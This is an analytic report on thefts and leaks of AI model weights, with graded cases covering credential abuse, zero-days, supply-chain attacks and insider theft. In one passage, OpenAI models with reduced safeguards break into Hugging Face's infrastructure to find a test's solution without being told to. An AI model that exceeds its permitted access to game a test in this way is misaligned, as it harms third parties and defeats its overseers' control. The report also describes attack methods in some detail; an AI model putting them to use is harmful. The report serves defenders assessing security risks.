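*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 someone replaced the model behind one of the services of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. The substitute was a version of publicly available weights that had been altered to refuse almost nothing. As far as is known, the intruder took no weights. The original model was open, so there was no secret to steal. A similar attack could still expose a secret model hosted in a similar way, because an intruder who can replace the files on a serving system can often read them too.

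Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but it does not report any loss of private weights. American accusations that Chinese developers copied leading models mostly concern distillation, so they don't belong in this record either.

### Testing the claim that no theft has been confirmed

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there had been no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Whether that is true depends on three definitions.

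The statement depends first on how theft is defined. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't contradict the statement if leaks don't count as theft. If theft covered every unauthorised release, the statement would have been wrong since at least 2022. The narrower meaning is the usual one, and it is useful because leaks and intrusions require different defences.

The second question is which models the statement covers. An intruder took the secret weights of NovelAI's commercial generator, which contradicts the statement if it covers all AI models but not if it covers only frontier models or leading general-purpose ones. The narrower reading is probably closer to what Bengio and colleagues meant, since they are mainly concerned with the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. But a reader who takes the sentence at face value would wrongly conclude that nobody has ever broken into a company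 and taken its model.

The third issue is what counts as confirmation. The NovelAI case is strong evidence against even the broad version of the statement, although the company's announcement mentioned only software and source code. The company confirmed the break-in, the files were public, and anyone with a decent graphics card could check that they produced NovelAI's pictures.

The accurate version is therefore that no theft of a *frontier* model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. None of the cases known by early December 2026 changes that. Fireworks comes closest, but the copying is unconfirmed and nothing suggests that the models were frontier models. If the company confirms it, the broad version will have a second counterexample, but the version limited to frontier models will still be accurate.

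The narrow version is also less reassuring than it sounds. Perhaps a dozen companies have ever had a frontier model that could be stolen, most of them for only a few years, and the public would learn of a theft only if the company noticed it and admitted it.

### How simple the methods were

| Case | What left or was exposed | Method | Theft or leak | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Image model and source code | Break-in to code repositories, way in unknown | Theft | 1 |
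| Stable Diffusion, 2022, and SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Image models before their release | Passed on after research access | Leak | 1 |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Four language models | Passed on after approved access | Leak | 1 |
| Miqu, 2024 | Rounded copy of an old Mistral model | Passed on by a customer's employee | Leak | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Apparently the largest model, a day early | Unknown | Unknown | None |
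| Fireworks, first breach, 2026 | Some customers' incomplete models | Misused internal credentials | Theft, if copied | 2 |
| Fireworks, second breach, 2026 | Customers' files, possibly no weights | Entry through a cloud provider | Theft, if copied | 2 |

The leaks took no hacking skill. Someone who already had the files uploaded them, which is well within the means of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker. At Fireworks, the intruders used credentials that the company's own systems accepted, and then a way in through a supplier. That takes a competent criminal, and there are many of them. The NovelAI intruder may have used a more sophisticated method, but breaking into a small start-up's repositories seldom requires one, and a state would not normally give away stolen secrets on 4chan.

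No one is known to have used a side channel, a tampered chip or a zero-day in any of these cases. A zero-day remains a real possibility only for how the NovelAI intruders got the weights and how the Fireworks intruders first got their credentials.

This list is biased, however. Every grade 1 case became public because someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly, or sell it to a single buyer, would have had good reason not to post them.

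## Break-ins through stolen credentials, software flaws and open servers

Most intruders get into a company's systems by tricking an employee, using an exposed password or key, exploiting a software flaw, or finding something the owner left open by mistake. None of these methods is specific to AI. They are also by far the best documented, so their frequency can be estimated from thousands of cases.

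### How each method works

Some intruders trick staff into giving them access. A fake login page can relay an employee's password and one-time code to the real site. The intruder keeps the session token, which the site uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in, and no longer needs the password. Other intruders call the help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a login reset. A physical security key defeats the fake page because it checks the site's address, but it doesn't help if the help desk agrees to replace it.

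**Using exposed keys.** Programs need credentials, such as keys, to connect to each other, and developers often paste a key into their code while testing. If they publish the code, anyone can use the key. Deleting the key later does little good, because code repositories keep old versions and criminals use software to search new code for keys. Criminals also get keys with infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and tokens from a computer. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that some infostealers now also collect the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

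**Exploiting flaws.** Many serious flaws let a stranger's input run as a command. For instance, a web server might execute a file that a stranger uploads. Once the maker issues a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and every customer who hasn't installed it remains exposed. A zero-day is a flaw with no patch yet, so the owner can only limit what an intruder does after getting in.

**Finding open data.** Someone can expose data by making a storage folder public, sending a link that opens more than intended, or connecting a control panel to the internet without a password. Attackers scan constantly for such mistakes. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes decoys posing as exposed AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

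### How often attackers use them

The largest public dataset is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied data on more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. The breaches occurred between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Its figures for how attackers first got in cover 20,023 breaches and exclude employees' mistakes and misuse.

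*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, has a narrower base, drawing on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's own investigations in 2025. Its percentages cover only the cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. It also gives separate figures for break-ins to cloud systems.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
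|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing by email (for Verizon, also by text message) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Deception in a live conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |

Software flaws come first in both general columns. Verizon's share for flaws rose from 20 per cent a year earlier, while its share for credentials fell from 22 per cent. Part of the fall comes from a change in counting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) explains that it began to track live deception separately, and that credentials would otherwise have stood at 16 per cent. These percentages also cover only the first step of a breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other tracked method.

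Verizon also collected more data in bulk this time from large extortion campaigns. One flaw in a popular product can add hundreds of victims to the count, so the share of break-ins attributed to flaws probably overstates their role in a theft aimed at one company.

The cloud column is the most relevant for an owner who keeps weights with a cloud provider. Deception and stolen credentials account for 54 per cent of the cases in that column and software flaws for only 6 per cent, probably because the provider patches much of the software and the customer's logins are easier to attack. Neither dataset has a figure for AI developers. Mandiant says that in 2025 it investigated attacks on companies developing AI, but it doesn't say how many.

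Companies are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of these flaws. Organisations in Verizon's sample fully fixed 26 per cent of the listed flaws they had in 2025, down from 38 per cent, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

Zero-days are harder to count. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines them as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Google's researchers counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures don't measure attacks or victims, and they include only flaws that someone detected and disclosed. The true number is probably higher, particularly for routers and security appliances, which seldom run software that would detect an intruder.

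Criminals as well as states use zero-days. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups and nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money. Sellers of commercial spyware and their customers used more than the traditional state groups did. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch appears. A company that installs every patch on the day of release would still be too late for many of these attacks.

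Verizon separately counts errors, which include mistakes that leave data open and emails sent to the wrong person. Errors of all kinds make up 8 per cent of breaches, but that figure leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

### Source code, signing keys and state secrets

Most breaches in these datasets involve ordinary business records, but in a smaller number of cases the same methods reached assets that their owners tried hard to protect.

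One of the clearest cases is the 2021 theft from the games company Electronic Arts. The thieves told the news site Motherboard that they bought a stolen session token for $10, used it to enter the company's internal chat, and got a new login code from IT support by saying they had lost a phone at a party. The company confirmed that it had lost source code. The thieves said they took 780 gigabytes, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. If that's accurate, tricking a help desk can be enough to start a theft as large as a frontier model, at least where nobody limits outgoing traffic.

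Lapsus$ used similar methods on larger companies in early 2022. It published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's source code, including code for Bing, and about 190 gigabytes from Samsung. It also took proprietary information from Nvidia. Microsoft reported that the group phoned help desks, sent repeated login prompts until a tired employee approved one, bought passwords from criminals, and paid insiders. Microsoft said the group had compromised only one of its own accounts, but did not say how. Nobody reported any loss of model weights in these cases.

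In 2023 Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the hackers use it to open government and business mailboxes as well. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found in 2024 that they had reached the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

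Microsoft still doesn't know how the group got the key. It first suggested the key had ended up in a file saved after a system crash, then admitted it had found no such file. The case is good evidence of what an intruder can do with a stolen credential and an unfixed flaw, but it isn't evidence for any particular method of stealing a signing key.

State hackers don't always need secret flaws either. Hackers in the Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies warned that the hackers behind such campaigns were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and said their agencies had not seen them use zero-days. Even national phone companies, which are well-resourced defenders, had left known flaws unfixed.

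Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure is weaker evidence of weight theft than its size implies. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to some image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the entire storage account. The account included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days after Wiz reported it. No one has reported a theft, and the models were meant to be public anyway. Still, the link had worked for almost three years, and it also allowed visitors to change or delete files.

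### What intruders have reached at AI companies

In early 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how its technology worked from a forum where employees discussed it. The breach stayed secret for more than a year, until the New York Times reported it in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the matter. They said the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and that executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. It has not explained how the intruder got in, so the case shows that a breach happened but not which method was used.

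The attacks on Ray came closer to the weights. Ray is free software that spreads model training or running across a cluster of machines. Its control panel accepted jobs without a password because its makers expected customers to keep Ray on a private network. Many customers connected it to the internet, where anyone could send it commands. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting this for seven months and had compromised hundreds of clusters. They mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the machines also held cloud credentials, database passwords and the companies' models, which the attackers could have copied or altered. Oligo did not name the victims or confirm that any weights were taken.

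AI companies also leak their own keys. Wiz examined 50 leading private AI companies in 2025 and found that 65 per cent had exposed working credentials on GitHub. One company's token gave access to about a thousand private models on Hugging Face. This is probably the shortest known route to secret weights, since such a token normally lets its holder download models without any further step. Only researchers are known to have found the token. In another case, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key exposed for two months. Anyone with the key could query dozens of unreleased or custom models but not download them.

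#### Stolen access and stolen models

Criminals have a steadier business in LLMjacking, the sale of stolen model access. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) describes underground markets for the credentials it requires. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists victims in finance, retail, technology and transport across North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Some victims faced daily charges above $100,000, and *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the cost to some businesses at up to $1 million. Mitchell reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

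Business Standard (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, describes such a theft from May 2026. An intruder with a long-term cloud key checked what the account could do and found the AI models blocked. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions, and completed the provider's requirements for access. Nearly 200,000 requests to the models followed within two minutes.

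Buyers of stolen access don't get any weights, which stay on the provider's machines. But an intruder who can raise an account's permissions to use a model might also be able to open the storage where a company keeps its own models. At Fireworks, intruders who apparently wanted access to sell also reached customers' incomplete models, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

Some criminals now take models deliberately. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Mandiant investigated several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026, in which technology, media and healthcare firms lost private models, source code and prompts. One healthcare victim lost drug research and its own AI model to a group that threatened to publish both. If "model" means weights, as it usually does, NovelAI is no longer the only company known to have lost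 a private model in a break-in. But the victims are unnamed, the accounts don't explain how the attackers got in, and a healthcare company's model is unlikely to be a frontier model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) also describes a Chinese state espionage group that sought proprietary AI research at North American academic, medical and military institutions. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the campaign ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Neither account mentions stolen weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, Google had not observed any direct attack on a frontier model by groups of this kind, though it could not see every attack.

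### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts private models and datasets as well as public ones. In July 2026 an intruder entered part of its live infrastructure by uploading a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company's systems process datasets. One was a feature that lets a dataset load code from elsewhere, and the other was a settings file in which text could run as a command. Each weakness let the intruder's code run on one of the company's machines.

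From that machine the intruder gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud and computing clusters, and used them to enter several more clusters over a weekend. The intrusion combined a software flaw with stolen credentials, as many ordinary break-ins do.

A system of AI agents, which are models that choose and take actions by themselves, carried out all of these steps through many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face's investigators also used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would normally take days. They first tried commercial models, but these refused to process real attack commands, so they ran an openly published model on their own machines instead.

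Days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solution, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

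Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no tampering with public models, public datasets or the software it distributes. When it published its account, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

The disclosure doesn't mention private weights. The assurance about public models concerns changes to files that anyone may download, so it doesn't show whether the intruder could have copied private weights. There is no evidence that it did, and the intruding models were looking for something else. A human thief with the same access might have looked for weights first.

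### What AI agents change

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that better operations need more people, time and money. AI agents weaken that assumption because they supply much of the skilled labour.

The strongest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute built a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which an amateur in OC1 could afford. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, never compromised this network.

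The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. An alert security team or the limits that OpenAI puts on public users might have stopped them. The result does mean that skill in moving through a network now costs much less for anyone who can get a capable model without safeguards, but not that anyone with $168 can steal from a frontier developer.

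Attackers outside the laboratory have been catching up quickly. Kutscher thought AI sped up attacks in 2025 but was not the direct cause of breaches. In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Google may have found it in time to prevent the planned attacks. By September, SiliconANGLE had reported that a criminal broke into a company's cloud systems, then set up AI agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents ran the scanning and fixed their own technical problems.

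Google said in the same September report that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Ten weeks later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That page advertises Google's defensive products, so its wording deserves some caution, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has nothing to sell, has described a similar trend. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency saw "a marked rise" in attacks from September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to commercial ones. The trade in stolen model access therefore also supplies attackers who carry out other break-ins.

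The British centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The familiar defences are therefore more urgent for owners of weights. Attackers are now likely to find a forgotten key or an open control panel sooner, where it might once have gone unnoticed for months, and a company that takes 43 days to patch gives an agent a long time to exploit the flaw. RAND's lower security levels are also less reassuring, since they assume attackers with little skill.

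### Grades

In the grades below, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung count as owners of other valuable assets rather than as AI companies, because the thieves took ordinary source code. The Hugging Face intrusion counts even though no person intended it, because the systems were live, the victim confirmed the breach, and the method would have worked equally well for a thief. The flaws that let the dataset in count as zero-days because Hugging Face fixed them only afterwards.

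| Method | Strongest case | What is known about weights | Grade | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | Electronic Arts, 2021; Lapsus$, 2022 | No known loss | 3 | Routine |
| Stolen or exposed credentials | Fireworks, 2026 | Intruders reached incomplete models; copying unconfirmed | 2 | Routine |
| Known flaws | Salt Typhoon | No known loss | 3 | Routine |
| Zero-days | Hugging Face, 2026 | No reported access to private weights | 2 | Repeated |
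| Data and servers left open | Ray clusters, from 2023 | Models within reach; copying unconfirmed | 2 | Routine |

Zero-days are graded "repeated" rather than "routine" because researchers still identify and name each one. The 2023 OpenAI breach and the extortion cases that Mandiant investigated don't raise any method's grade, because it is not known how the attackers got in. If the healthcare company in the Mandiant cases publicly confirmed that it lost weights and explained how the thieves got in, that method would move to grade 1.

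## Attacks through suppliers and shared software

An intruder who can't get into a well-defended company directly may find a weaker one that it depends on. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder reaches the target through a supplier or through software that the target takes from others. There are three routes:

- products and services the target uses, such as monitoring software or a cloud provider
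- code the target builds into its own software, much of it free packages that strangers maintain
- vendors that hold the target's data or handle its assets

An attacker who compromises one supplier can reach thousands of victims, because the supplier sends the same software to every customer and many customers install updates automatically. The victim's defences may not detect the attack, because the update comes from the usual server with a valid signature and the product already has permission to run. Security tools are especially useful to an attacker because, as Trend Micro points out, a scanner needs broad access to settings files and memory to work. If a vendor holds the data, the theft happens on machines that the data's owner doesn't monitor.

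### SolarWinds, XZ and Bybit

The American company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that monitors a customer's network and therefore needs wide access to it. Hackers had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019, and how they did so is still not publicly known. They put malware on the machine that built Orion from its source code. Whenever a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. SolarWinds digitally signed the resulting software and, from March 2020, sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

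Up to 18,000 customers installed a SolarWinds Orion software update that contained a backdoor. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who then chose which victims to pursue. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised. Microsoft said the intruders had downloaded some of its source code, including parts of its Azure cloud software. They also stole the hacking tools that the security company FireEye used to test clients' defences. FireEye uncovered the campaign in December 2020, after someone registered a second phone for an employee's login. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. A state can also own the supplier, as American and West German intelligence did with the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

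Attackers showed the same patience with shared code in the XZ case. XZ is a free compression library that most Linux systems include. For years, one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful fixes, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin eventually let Jia Tan publish releases.

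In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of XZ with a backdoor. Most of it was in files that looked like test data, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the release archives, not in the public code that other programmers review. The backdoor targeted the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers. That program doesn't use XZ itself, but several versions of Linux connect it to another component that does. Anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in.

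Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. There is no known victim, so XZ counts as a serious attempt rather than a successful theft. Most machines that train and serve AI models run Linux, so a wider release could have put the backdoor inside AI companies.

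In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by compromising Safe, the supplier of its wallet software. Bybit's staff approved transfers through Safe's website, although Safe didn't hold the coins. The hackers tricked a Safe developer into running malicious code, stole the developer's cloud session tokens, and changed how the website behaved for Bybit's wallet only. Several people at Bybit then approved what looked like a routine transfer but gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers restored the website about two minutes later. Investigators found no break-in to Bybit's own systems, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

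Requiring a second person's approval adds little protection for weights if an attacker controls what both people see. Bybit had several approvers, but they all relied on the same altered page.

### The PyTorch test version, December 2022

The nightly build of PyTorch, a daily test version of the machine-learning framework, needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The installer gave priority to the public copy, so developers who installed the nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the malicious one.

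The package collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, the keys used to log in to other servers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, each smaller than 100 kilobytes. Those files could total no more than about 100 megabytes, enough for only a very small model. The stolen keys were the greater danger because they might have given access to training servers, but nobody has reported such a break-in. The person behind the package claimed to be a security researcher and to have deleted the data.

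### LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

LiteLLM is a free package that lets an application use models from many AI companies through one interface. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free security scanner. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March attackers redirected the version labels that users' systems rely on to fetch Trivy, so those systems fetched a malicious release. LiteLLM's build system was one of them. Five days later the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

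LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so anyone who inspected LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong. Customers who used its official ready-made installation were unaffected because it specified exact package versions instead of fetching the newest.

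A bug in the malware led to its discovery. According to Snyk, the malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, repeating this until one programmer's computer ran out of memory.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports figures from the security company CloudSEK and lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Samsung among those potentially affected. CPO Magazine reports that CloudSEK counted 434,000 automated build systems and warned that its figures describe possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

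That warning is justified. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month. That averages about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, which is how long LiteLLM says the packages were available. The times NHS Digital gives imply about three hours, but even that would mean only about 400,000 downloads at the average rate, and many of those would have been older, safe versions.

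One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

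Based on court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web lists the stolen data as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The list includes no model weights, and a training-data supplier such as Mercor doesn't normally need its customers' weights. Its customers had more reason to worry about their training methods, since Mercor might know how they select and label data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach.

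It is not clear how Lapsus$ got the data. Nolan cites researchers who believe TeamPCP had begun working with the group, which would explain the connection but not prove it. If the claimed size is right, somebody took as much data from Mercor as a frontier model might occupy, though interview videos were probably less closely guarded than weights would be.

A blog post by the security company Halborn (2026) also links the Mercor breach to unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model. The post is weak evidence for that link, which concerns use of the model rather than theft of its weights.

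### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is an unusually complete account from inside the company.

In May an employee accidentally published an administrator's key to an internal tool. The company deleted the file about three hours later but forgot to cancel the key. On 10 October an intruder used the key to take over the tool, which contained a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The intruder used that token to steal more tokens from two engineers.

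LiteLLM's release system accepted source code only from the company's own GitHub organisation, BerriAI. The intruder created a lookalike organisation called Berri-AI and tried to change the system to accept code from there. GitHub rejected the change because it lacked the required approval, but the intruder used the owner's token to override the rejection. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so the intruder could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

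LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built and signed the malicious version. After the March attack, it had advised customers to check the signatures on its ready-made installations, but the malicious version would probably have passed that check. A signature shows only which system produced a file, so it would be valid even if an attacker controlled that system.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that people downloaded the package about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

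Whether attackers could reach model weights depended on the victim. As in other LLMjacking cases, the danger was that stolen cloud credentials might also give access to the storage for a developer's own models. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* quotes CloudSEK's warning about the March attack that thieves with valid credentials can simply log in, which is much harder to detect.

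### Who was aiming at AI companies

The March attackers seem to have reached AI companies mostly by chance. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces their campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages, then to another security scanner, and then to LiteLLM and a package from the telecoms company Telnyx, which suggests they attacked whatever their stolen credentials gave them access to. In May another campaign put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. One of the Python packages came from Mistral, but it was only the software customers use to connect to its models. LiteLLM's account of the campaign mentions no theft of weights.

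The October attacker was more selective. Jensen and Wang found that the search through LiteLLM's internal systems focused on tokens for using AI models. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes thefts of the same kind of token linked to breaches at companies that supply software developers. Criminals now deliberately look for AI companies' credentials, but apparently for LLMjacking. The PyTorch package also targeted AI developers, though its author's purpose is uncertain.

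None of these attackers is known to have looked for weights, but a widespread attack can conceal a narrow purpose. The SolarWinds hackers pursued fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who installed their backdoor, and the code on Safe's website acted only against Bybit. Someone who wanted frontier weights could put code into a popular package and have it act only at a handful of companies, leaving everyone else who installed it with little to notice. Luck also played a large part in exposing XZ, which slowed down logins, and the March version of LiteLLM, which crashed a computer. A more careful attacker might avoid such visible effects.

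### Grades

Mercor counts here as an AI company because it produces training data, although it isn't a frontier developer. Fireworks appears twice, as the victim when intruders entered through its cloud provider and as the vendor when intruders reached its customers' models. Tampered hardware still has its own grades.

| Route | Strongest case | What is known about weights | Grade | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
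| Products and services the target uses | Second Fireworks breach, 2026; SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders reached files that may not have included weights | 2 | Repeated |
| Code the target builds in | Mercor through LiteLLM, 2026 | No weights among the data reportedly taken | 2 | Repeated |
| Vendors that hold the target's data or handle its assets | Customers of Fireworks, 2026; Bybit, 2025 | Intruders reached customers' incomplete models; copying unconfirmed | 2 | Routine |

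The label for shared code covers only takeovers of packages that people already trust. It excludes new packages with misleading names, which criminals upload so often that researchers only count them. Data loss through vendors is routine because one campaign can involve so many customers. Nolan recalls that in 2023 one gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer tool MOVEit to breach hundreds of organisations, affecting nearly 100 million people.

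## Theft by employees and recruited insiders

An employee with permission to open a file doesn't need to trick a help desk or tamper with an update. Insiders turn into thieves in four main ways:

- an employee leaves for a rival, or to found one, and takes material along
- someone outside recruits or pays an employee who stays in the job
- someone coerces an employee, for instance through blackmail or threats to family
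- someone takes the job under false pretences from the start

Different kinds of insiders call for different precautions. A careful identity check at hiring may stop an impostor, but not an honest engineer who takes a bribe five years later. People who leave for a rival often copy files shortly before they resign, so a company can look closely at what they did in those weeks. That review would miss a coerced employee, who may never resign.

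### Why permitted access gets past so many barriers

Logins, security keys and software updates keep out people who shouldn't be on the network, but they do little to stop insiders, who already have access. Encrypting a stored file doesn't help much either, because the system decrypts it for anyone with the right permissions. Insiders also know where the valuable files are, and often what triggers the alarms. The defences that still work against them are limits on what each person can read, a second person's approval, and checks on what leaves the network.

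An insider may not know who will receive the material. A recruiter can pose as a headhunter, a consultancy or an investor, and pay for something harmless first. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from Americans with security clearances. He paid some people to write reports for what he said were clients in Asia, and passed the reports to Chinese intelligence. An AI engineer has little reason to find such an offer strange, since companies compete hard for AI staff and interviewers routinely ask about earlier work.

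### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and a system that monitored outgoing data. It also restricted the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them, including Ding.

According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding pasted confidential material into the Notes app on his work laptop between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded more than 1,000 of them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the monitoring was better at spotting the original files. Ding did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered in June 2022 to make him its chief technology officer for about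 $14,800 a month, or that he had founded his own Chinese company by May 2023.

Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files, to a second account, on 2 December 2023. He was in China, and a colleague was scanning his badge at the office to make it look as if he were there. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google still didn't know about the first thousand files. It searched his network history only after learning on 29 December that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then the first upload was 19 months old. Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

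The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. Google did detect the December uploads, but it discovered the much larger earlier theft because of an investor pitch.

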